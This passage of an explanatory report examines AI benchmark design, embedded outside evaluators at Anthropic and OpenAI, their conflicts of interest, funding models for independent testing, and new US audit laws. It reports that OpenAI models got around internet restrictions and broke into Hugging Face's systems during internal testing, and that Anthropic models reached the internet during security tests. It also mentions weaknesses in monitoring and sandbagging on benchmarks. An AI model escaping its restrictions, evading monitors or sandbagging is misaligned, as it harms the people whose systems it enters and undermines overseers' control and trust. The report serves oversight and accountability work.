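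Every AI model in the simulation has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Each of the 13 benchmarks weights these abilities differently, and a model's score is the weighted sum plus noise. Customer satisfaction depends on the same abilities, weighted by what customers need. The researchers measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that benchmark.

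When all the benchmarks were private instead of public, the gap narrowed on ten of them and widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on these three widened in all ten runs with language models.

The reason is that the simulation gives private benchmarks a somewhat different mix of abilities. The score changes by

Σ ability × (hidden weight − public weight),

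while satisfaction stays the same if the abilities do. Suppose a clinical benchmark officially gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning 0.35, but its hidden questions weight them equally. A model with 0.5 for knowledge and 0.8 for reasoning would score 0.605 with the official weights and 0.65 with the hidden ones. The higher score makes it look like a better medical model, although nothing about it has changed. In the simulation, developers had invested more in reasoning than in knowledge because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it more.

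Keeping questions hidden had no consistent effect by itself. When the hidden questions had the same weights as the public ones, each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs, about what chance would produce.

The pattern held with several language models, and runs with fixed rules gave the same direction of change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks, so the result does not depend much on how the developers make decisions. Real markets may still behave differently, because the researchers chose the abilities, the customers' needs and the hidden weights. When they counted only the customers who care most about safety, the gap changed from narrowing to widening, or the reverse, on four of the 13 benchmarks. With a different set of opening benchmarks, the clinical and legal gaps never widened in the runs with fixed rules.

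In those runs, 93% to 96% of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, so secrecy hardly affected what developers built. The simulation also does not model memorised answers separately, so it provides little evidence about the main purpose of a holdout. Dave and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses. The most useful one concerns whether a benchmark's hidden questions need the same abilities as those described publicly, which is easy to check.

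MLCommons balances its public and hidden prompt sets, but the more closely the public prompts match the hidden ones, the more useful they are to developers practising for the hidden test.

### A supervised exam for models

Wohnig and colleagues want to add supervised exams to the existing open benchmarks. Models would answer secret questions in identical sealed environments, with a record of every input and output. Any developer could enter by paying for the computing. The organisers would regularly replace questions and publish the old ones for research and practice.

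Their prototype, PeerBench, relies on a community of volunteers:

1. A contributor writes a test with a scoring program and registers a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the test.
2. The registered models each answer the test once, and the contributor records the scores.
3. At least three reviewers rate its quality from −1 to 2.
4. The rating and the contributor's reputation determine how much the test counts.
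5. When newer tests replace it, the platform publishes the test, the answers and the reviews, and anyone can check them against the fingerprint.

With *q* for the rating and ρ for the contributor's reputation, the provisional formula for a test's weight is

*w* = max(0, 0.7*q* + 0.3 · min(2, ρ/100)).

A test rated 0 has a weight of 0.6 if its contributor has a reputation of 200. A contributor with no reputation would need a rating of about 0.86 to get the same weight, so a well-known contributor's poor test can count as much as a newcomer's fairly good one. Reviewers gain reputation by agreeing with the consensus. This discourages careless reviews, but a specialist who spots an error that everyone else missed loses reputation.

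The fingerprint proves that nobody changed the questions after registration, but not that the contributor kept them secret. The prototype also lacks the sealed environment, since it sends questions to models through connections the developers provide. Wohnig and colleagues rely on penalties, including the loss of a deposit, to deter cheating.

The timing of a test can also make it unfair. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that a chosen group of models had failed, which put those models at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B can each solve half of all ferry problems, but not the same half. If the test contains only problems that A failed, A scores zero and B looks far better. To avoid this, Wohnig and colleagues propose that people would ideally write the questions before the models are released, test all the models at the same time and never reuse the questions.

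That ideal makes developers wait for the next exam, and models tested in different exams are hard to compare. PeerBench therefore mostly scores models on request, despite some risk of leaks. A new model's score stays preliminary until the platform has retired every test that was in use when the model arrived.

The ideal scheme also needs a constant supply of good questions. At the prices Barber and Denain report for most practice tasks, 500 new questions would cost $100,000 to $1 million per exam, excluding reviewers and computing. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that an existing body such as NIST or MLCommons could run the exams, funded by entry fees and public money. LiveBench already offers a simpler alternative, in which one research team replaces questions every month and publishes them after use. It needs no deposits or reputation scores, but it depends on that team's willingness to continue.

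## Agreements between developers and outside evaluators

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but outside evaluators need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased one or to find out how the company trains and monitors its models. Until recently, these agreements mostly let evaluators test a version of a model remotely. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began to let evaluators work inside their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment when the evaluators' access to systems, staff and documents is comparable to that of employees who do similar work.

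### What unpaid evaluators depend on

The non-profit METR took no payment for its embedded work at Anthropic, and Transluce, another non-profit, takes none from OpenAI, so neither can lose a fee by displeasing the developer. But the developer still decides what the evaluators see, how long they have, what they can publish and whether they can return.

An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how limited access and time affect outside evaluators' work. During internal testing, OpenAI's models had got around restrictions on internet access and broken into the systems of the website Hugging Face. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the models had done. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that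 they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More money might have paid for more staff, but the investigators would still have needed OpenAI to give them access to the model.

Evaluators who see confidential data usually need permission to publish it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. Developers may also want publication delayed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw, but the public hears about the problem later.

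An evaluator's hope of being invited back is harder to deal with because it leaves no trace. An evaluator who writes "some concerns" instead of "serious concerns" to stay on good terms with a developer may not notice doing it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors. METR's social ties and its dependence on Anthropic for access are good reasons to want other evaluators as well, but they aren't evidence that METR has softened a finding.

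### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to set minimum standards for such work. Its standard, AEF-1, lists the conditions an outside evaluation must meet to count as independent, and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Transluce has promised to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

Under section 2.2 of AEF-1, the company under evaluation must not have "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. The disclosures include any stake a competitor holds in the evaluator and whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

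The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has criticised both the forum and its standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, November 2026) maps the links between AI companies, billionaires who invest in them, charities those billionaires fund, and evaluators those charities support. Staff move between all these organisations. Using a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, Bak-Coleman considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He suggests imagining the same links between oil companies and the groups that check their pollution.

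People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In December, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps.

Bak-Coleman's clearest example is the employment question, which asks whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals normally ask about past ties too, and *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. According to Bak-Coleman, one member of METR's team at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist answer was "No". He also names a researcher who had recently left OpenAI and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, although the report's checklist did not show the researcher's recent job there.

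The question's wording supports Bak-Coleman's reading of it. However, a job offer from the developer is a potential conflict of interest, so the general duty to disclose in section 2.4 should cover it. His source for the job discussions is METR's own disclosures, so METR did not hide them. The problem is that the checklist relies on evaluators to volunteer such facts, so a reader who looks only at the answers could miss them. The forum could fix this by asking about the past few years and any current job discussions.

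He is also right that section 2.2, as he quotes it, covers control by the developer but not by its competitors. Under that rule, OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic, although the evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake. His example is Goodfire, which studies the internals of models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI's models. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Disclosure may be enough for a small stake, but control is different because a competitor that controlled an evaluator could profit from a harsh report. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the experts who write their guidelines. An expert with ties to a maker of a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

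Bak-Coleman also objects that donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The wealth behind some of the main evaluators depends on the industry. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, a large increase in giving by Coefficient Giving depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. Such donors could lose money if an evaluation damaged a company, and readers should know that. But Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, so this kind of funding does not rule out investigations that are awkward for AI companies.

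He also says that AEF-1 cannot address the incentive that hope of future access gives evaluators. No disclosure rule could, because every evaluator who wants to repeat the work has this incentive. Contracts guaranteeing several years of access would reduce it, as would having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" too.

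Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive internal access and would publish its results. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff could use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic also named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

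OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table below compares the agreements' scope and terms with METR's at Anthropic. It draws on the evaluators' announcements and on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
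| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how much AI speeds up its research | Employee-like access; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |
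| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks; OpenAI can request redactions; no publication of results on internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks, but pays Transluce no fee. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It has editorial control of its report, and an unredacted version goes to the safety committee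 of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. Transluce will examine at least one such model. Outsiders can already test released models, so unreleased ones are a main reason for having embedded evaluators. If the team found that an internal model deceived its users, the board's committee would learn about it but the public would not.

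Apollo Research has a different restriction, which is that it cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo Research could report this if it found the gap in the system's logs or if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo Research could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions. The rule prevents rumours from being published as findings, but OpenAI can also use it to keep facts that only its staff know out of the report.

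NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to speak to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

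These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and Mowshowitz makes the same complaint, though he welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal gives some reassurance about Goodfire's motives, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI is in an awkward position to criticise it.

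Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to what Charnock and colleagues recommend, which is continuous work with the same access as the company's own risk staff. But it doesn't fully meet Anthropic's own criteria for independence, under which an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR uses Anthropic's hardware, offices and AI models for the work, which is hard to avoid when the evidence has to stay on the company's systems.

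### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, so its reviews are the best available evidence of whether an evaluator will criticise a developer it depends on for access.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR criticised the small sample and wording of a staff survey that formed part of Anthropic's evidence, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it to agree that the risk was very low. It said that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

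The October review covered a different part of Anthropic's next report, on the risk that misaligned models would cause harm in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, broadly agreed that this risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

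METR had much better access for the November assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

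The access let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

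METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and its reporting in November, when it also questioned whether Anthropic had applied its own threshold correctly. An evaluator that only wanted to be invited back would be unlikely to do this. But METR agreed both times with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. This may be because the risk was low, and METR's reliance on its own tests in May supports that explanation. The record does not yet include the harder case, in which an evaluator tells a developer that its models are too dangerous to use.

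According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

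Anthropic had more formal power over the October review than the November one, since it could have vetoed the October review, but it made redactions only in November. This is most likely because the November team had seen far more confidential material. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how much a developer interferes, and better access may often lead to more of them. Replacing the veto with a right to redact is still an improvement. Before October, a developer could have stopped a critical review without most people knowing it existed. Now that Anthropic has announced that METR will publish its results, people would notice if a report did not appear.

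The problems with benchmarks also affect embedded evaluators. METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores. On this index, Anthropic's recent progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more to benchmarks. METR could not settle this from eleven weeks inside one company, because the second explanation depends on how that company's competitors train their models.

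### Whether access produces evidence

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Outsiders have mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, too early for such a test to catch. A misaligned model could also do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the safeguards around a model, and a tester cannot see from outside whether, for example, monitoring covers every use.

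Early results support this argument. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Preparing data for outsiders can also help. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during security tests and reported three incidents. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

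These findings mostly help the developer, which can then fix the fault. The public also needs evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Financial auditors check accounts against established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Scores on alignment benchmarks are not a reliable substitute, since developers may have trained their models to do well on them. An evaluator's verdict therefore depends heavily on judgement, and other experts can't challenge that judgement without seeing the evidence.

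A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's models are highly dangerous, and an evaluator then reports that the risk is low. Suppose also that this evaluator would report low risk in 95% of cases where that was true and in 30% of cases where the danger was high. By Bayes' theorem, the reader should now put the chance of high danger at

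0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95),

or about 7%. If weak methods or the wish to be invited back raised the 30% to 60%, the answer would be about 14%. A reader who sees only the verdict can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. The evidence behind the verdict would help, because the reader could judge how likely the evaluator was to miss a danger.

Developers have real secrets to protect, and an evaluator such as METR should not publish how to train a more powerful model. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting developers redact sensitive information, but never simply because a finding is unfavourable. They also recommend a statement of whether the redactions affect the conclusions. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research rules out redacting findings merely because they are unfavourable, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo, says that Apollo can publicly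 explain the limits of its work. Developers could go further and release redacted evidence after a fixed delay, as some benchmark makers do with retired questions. For example, details of how fast Anthropic was improving its models in October 2026 will be worth much less to its competitors two years later.

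## Who pays for independent tests and who licenses the testers

Testers often take money from the companies they test because many people use a good benchmark but few pay for it. Epoch AI took OpenAI's money to build FrontierMath because a benchmark of that size was expensive, and Arena sells tests to the companies it ranks.

### Why good benchmarks attract too little money

One person's use of a published score leaves it just as useful to the next, and nobody has to pay to read it. Economists call this a public good and expect private companies to produce too little of it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out the argument for AI tests. A benchmark has some validity *B*, which is worth *V*(*B*) to society, but its maker can collect only a share α of that value. If *I* is the maker's investment and *C*(*I*) is what it costs, the maker stops investing when

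α · *V*′(*B*) · ∂*B*/∂*I* = *C*′(*I*).

The left side is the maker's own gain from investing slightly more, and the right side is the extra cost. For society as a whole the equation has no α, so the best level of investment is higher. Suppose spending *x* million dollars on a benchmark creates 20√*x* million dollars of value for its users. The best amount for society is then $100 million, but a maker that collects 30% of the value will spend only $9 million. It can collect more by keeping the test private and charging for results, but the customers with the most reason to pay are the developers it tests.

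Benchmarks also wear out. In the model, an item's power to separate the best models is

*d* = φ(θ − *c*) · (1 − *z*),

where θ is the item's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and φ is a curve that peaks when the two are equal. The exposure *z* runs from 0 to 1 and covers both leaks and practice on similar tasks. The ferry question does nothing to separate models that all get it right. A question of ideal difficulty with an exposure of 0.6 keeps 40% of its power. The maker therefore has to keep buying new and harder items, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises faster and faster with difficulty because few experts can write them.

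Their evidence is pay data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. Workers earned more per hour there than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points larger for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The data show that harder work costs more, but not that the cost rises at an increasing rate, and they cover many tasks besides writing benchmarks. Some hard tests, such as ARC Prize's puzzles and Epoch AI's Erdős test, also need few elite question writers. The assumption is more plausible in law or medicine, where an expert has to judge the answer.

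Esposito and Zhang also add an equation for a company's influence over what a benchmark measures. If item *j* would normally have the weight ω⁰, company *i* can change it to

ω = ω⁰ + λ · ℓ · *a*,

where ℓ is the company's effort to influence the test and λ is how easily the test's makers give way. The last term, *a*, records whether the item suits the company's models. Suppose a benchmark gives arithmetic and contract drafting a weight of 0.5 each, and a company's model scores 90% on the first and 60% on the second, or 75% overall. If lobbying adds 0.5 to the weight of arithmetic, the overall score rises to 80% (once the weights are rescaled to add up to one), although the model is the same.

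In practice, companies are more likely to influence which items or tests people use than to change numerical weights. Whatever its motives, OpenAI did this when it chose the occupations for GDPval and when it advised people to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The model contains no measurements of influence, but it predicts that the reward for influencing a test grows with the consequences of the score. A law that relies on a benchmark therefore gives companies more reason to shape that benchmark.

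### Four ways to pay

| Who pays | Working example | Whom the tester depends on | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested company | Arena | The customers it grades | No known case of a payment changing a rank at Arena, but serious failures in credit rating |
| Philanthropy | Epoch AI | A few large donors | Much independent work on AI, but uncertain income |
| Government | UK AI Security Institute | Politicians for money, developers for access | A large specialist staff, but limited public reporting |
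| Compulsory pooled fees | The US regulator of company auditors | Lawmakers and whoever distributes the money | Long use in finance and medicine, none yet in AI testing |

Philanthropic funding lets testers avoid relying on money from the companies they test, but Koivula and Tlaie (2025) call it unpredictable and too small to meet growing demand in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Epoch AI, for example, has received so much from Coefficient Giving that it could have to make large cuts if that donor's priorities changed.

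Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The fund would choose and pay the testers, who would have to stop testing any one company after a set period.

The plan relies on companies joining voluntarily, and Meta's Oversight Board shows why that is a weakness. The board hears appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust and cannot dismiss a board member without the trustees' consent. But according to Kalkar and colleagues, the board still needs Meta to top up the trust. A voluntary fund can protect testers who publish an unwelcome result this year, but it cannot protect their budget in later years, whereas compulsory fees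 can.

### Lessons from credit ratings and company audits

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that did not get the top grade, AAA, from one agency could go to another. Agencies that wanted repeat business therefore had a reason to be lenient. Securities backed by risky mortgages got top grades, which investors relied on. When the housing market collapsed, those securities lost their value.

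Shopping for ratings inflates them even if every agency is honest. If three agencies make independent errors of the same typical size and the bank publishes only the highest grade, that grade will be too high by about 0.85 of a typical error on average. This is the best-of-N effect again, with agencies in place of model versions.

The US government had also designated the agencies, which made their grades look more trustworthy but did not change who chose or paid them. An AI law that licenses testers and lets developers pick among them would leave the same incentive in place. Shopping for a lenient tester is harder in AI for now because there are few qualified testers, but it will get easier as the market grows. However, outsiders can repeat a test of a public model and expose an inflated score, at least if they have comparable questions.

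Company audits failed in a similar way. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars for consulting work. Koivula and Tlaie write that the auditor overlooked signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit regulator that inspects auditors' work.

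Public companies fund the PCAOB through a mandatory "accounting support fee", which a 2010 law extended to brokers and dealers. Those that refuse to pay face legal action, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board's budget. A company therefore can't punish the PCAOB for a harsh inspection by cutting its income.

However, this fee pays only for supervising the auditors, and companies still pay their own auditors. The PCAOB is a good precedent for a body that checks AI testers' work, but a weaker one for a fund that hires the testers. Drug regulation is a closer precedent for such a fund. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and they cannot take a drug to a more lenient agency. But the companies still run the clinical trials themselves, so the regulator mostly reviews tests it did not carry out.

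AI testing could adopt compulsory fees, inspections of testers, and bans on testers selling other services to the companies they test, but it doesn't yet have settled rules like accounting's.

### Two plans for AI

The plan by Kalkar and colleagues goes further than the PCAOB, since a fund administrator would collect the fees and also hire the testers. It would work like this:

1. Companies pay in advance, on a sliding scale that depends on how much testing their systems need. A public body approves the fees and the fund's budget.
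2. Licensed testers bid for each job with a plan that covers their questions, methods and the evidence they need.
3. A committee with fixed terms compares the bids on quality and security first and on cost afterwards. If several are good enough, it can rotate the work among them.
4. The company can object that a tester has a conflict of interest or lacks the skills, but it cannot choose a replacement.
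5. The fund pays as the tester completes agreed stages of the work, whatever the result.

Neither companies nor testers would help govern the fund, and the administrator would not see the findings. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the funders nor the original testers could block.

The plan removes the tester's reason to please the developer, but it makes testers dependent on the fund. If politicians or one school of thought gained control of the committee, a tester it disliked might have no other customers. The process could also be too slow. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading labs release a model about every two months, so a company could replace a model before the committee had finished comparing bids. They acknowledge that most of the institutions in their plan do not exist yet.

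*Frontier AI Auditing*, published ten months earlier, lists several possible sources of funding for audits, including insurers, regulators, business customers and industry levies, but says there is too little evidence to recommend one. It describes insurers as promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. That incentive is weak for a catastrophe so large that the insurer could not pay the claims.

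| Question | Kalkar and colleagues | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|
| What do the testers examine? | An AI product in a particular use | The whole company, including its security and unreleased models |
| Who pays them? | Companies, through a compulsory fund | No recommendation yet |
| Who chooses them? | The fund's committee | Unsettled, with standard contracts to discourage shopping |
| Who checks their work? | A licensing and oversight body, which may be private | A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, with government approval of its standards |

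*Frontier AI Auditing* relies more on rules for individual auditors. It says lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, and people should wait before moving between auditors and developers. It also recommends that auditors avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other professions often limit one client's share to 10% or 15%. An AI auditor could hardly meet such a limit, because even 15% requires at least seven clients of equal size and there are few frontier labs. The paper says the limit may have to be higher.

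It also called for progress on new ways to pay by the end of 2026. The laws California and Illinois passed that year still let the tested company pay.

### What the laws require

| Law or proposal | Must a developer get an outside check? | Does it license the testers? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (in law) | No | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 (in law) | Yes, a yearly audit from 2028 | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (in law) | No, it is a voluntary pilot | Yes, up to five |
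| FRONTIER AI Act, July version (US bill) | Yes, every six months | Yes |
| Great American AI Act (US draft) | Yes, twice a year | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that sign it | No |

California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It requires a state agency to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. Applicants have to submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations. Developers that do may pay market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the recognised standards counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

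This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to look for a lenient tester. The law guards against that by letting the agency suspend or end a tester's designation, for example over a conflict of interest. The agency must also set up working groups on standards that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know how the systems work, but their role also gives the companies an opening for the kind of influence in Esposito and Zhang's equation. Competitors may oppose criteria that favour one company but accept those that suit them all.

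Illinois does the reverse, requiring audits without licensing auditors. Its law covers developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and from 2028 an outside auditor must check every year whether they comply with it and with related disclosure rules. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer picks the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the findings. (This is the Senate's version, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no later amendment.)

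The developer's framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous. The auditor checks whether the company followed the framework, but the law does not require the auditor to test a model. If a framework sets its thresholds on public benchmarks, as xAI's does, a company could pass the audit by applying those thresholds correctly, even if contamination or sandbagging had made the scores meaningless.

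The developer also decides what to redact from the audit report before publishing it. The law firm DLA Piper notes in its summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. A company that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The first fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers.

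Illinois will also collect compulsory fees from large developers, divided in proportion to each developer's share of the costs. The state can spend the money only on administering the law, so it would need another law to pay auditors from these pooled fees.

Connecticut's law lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five organisations for a pilot and requires an evaluation of the pilot, according to a summary by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Kalkar and colleagues report that companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia has only commissioned a study of the idea.

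At the federal level, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have the government license testers that large developers then hire. It would protect testers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would make it safer for them to publish harsh findings, but would also protect careless testers. The July version of the FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months by a tester licensed by the Department of Commerce.

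Neither is law. By early December, Congress had three major proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): a revised FRONTIER Act; the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before an advanced model's release; and the SAFE AI Act, a draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

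Developers are also trying to shape these rules. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic that would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. This would encourage testers to focus on those dangers and neglect more common harms.

Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks can help decide which general-purpose models face extra duties because of systemic risks, so a developer may prefer a low score. Companies can sign the Act's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The Code requires outside evaluations of such models unless the company can't find qualified evaluators, an exception that could matter a great deal while they are so few. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

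Under these rules, a benchmark can still become outdated while regulators rely on it. When a company uses a score to show compliance, Esposito and Zhang would require it to disclose when the test last changed, whether anyone had checked the test for contamination, and who wrote its hardest questions. A regulator could then reject a score from a test that no longer distinguished between models.

### Government institutes as test makers

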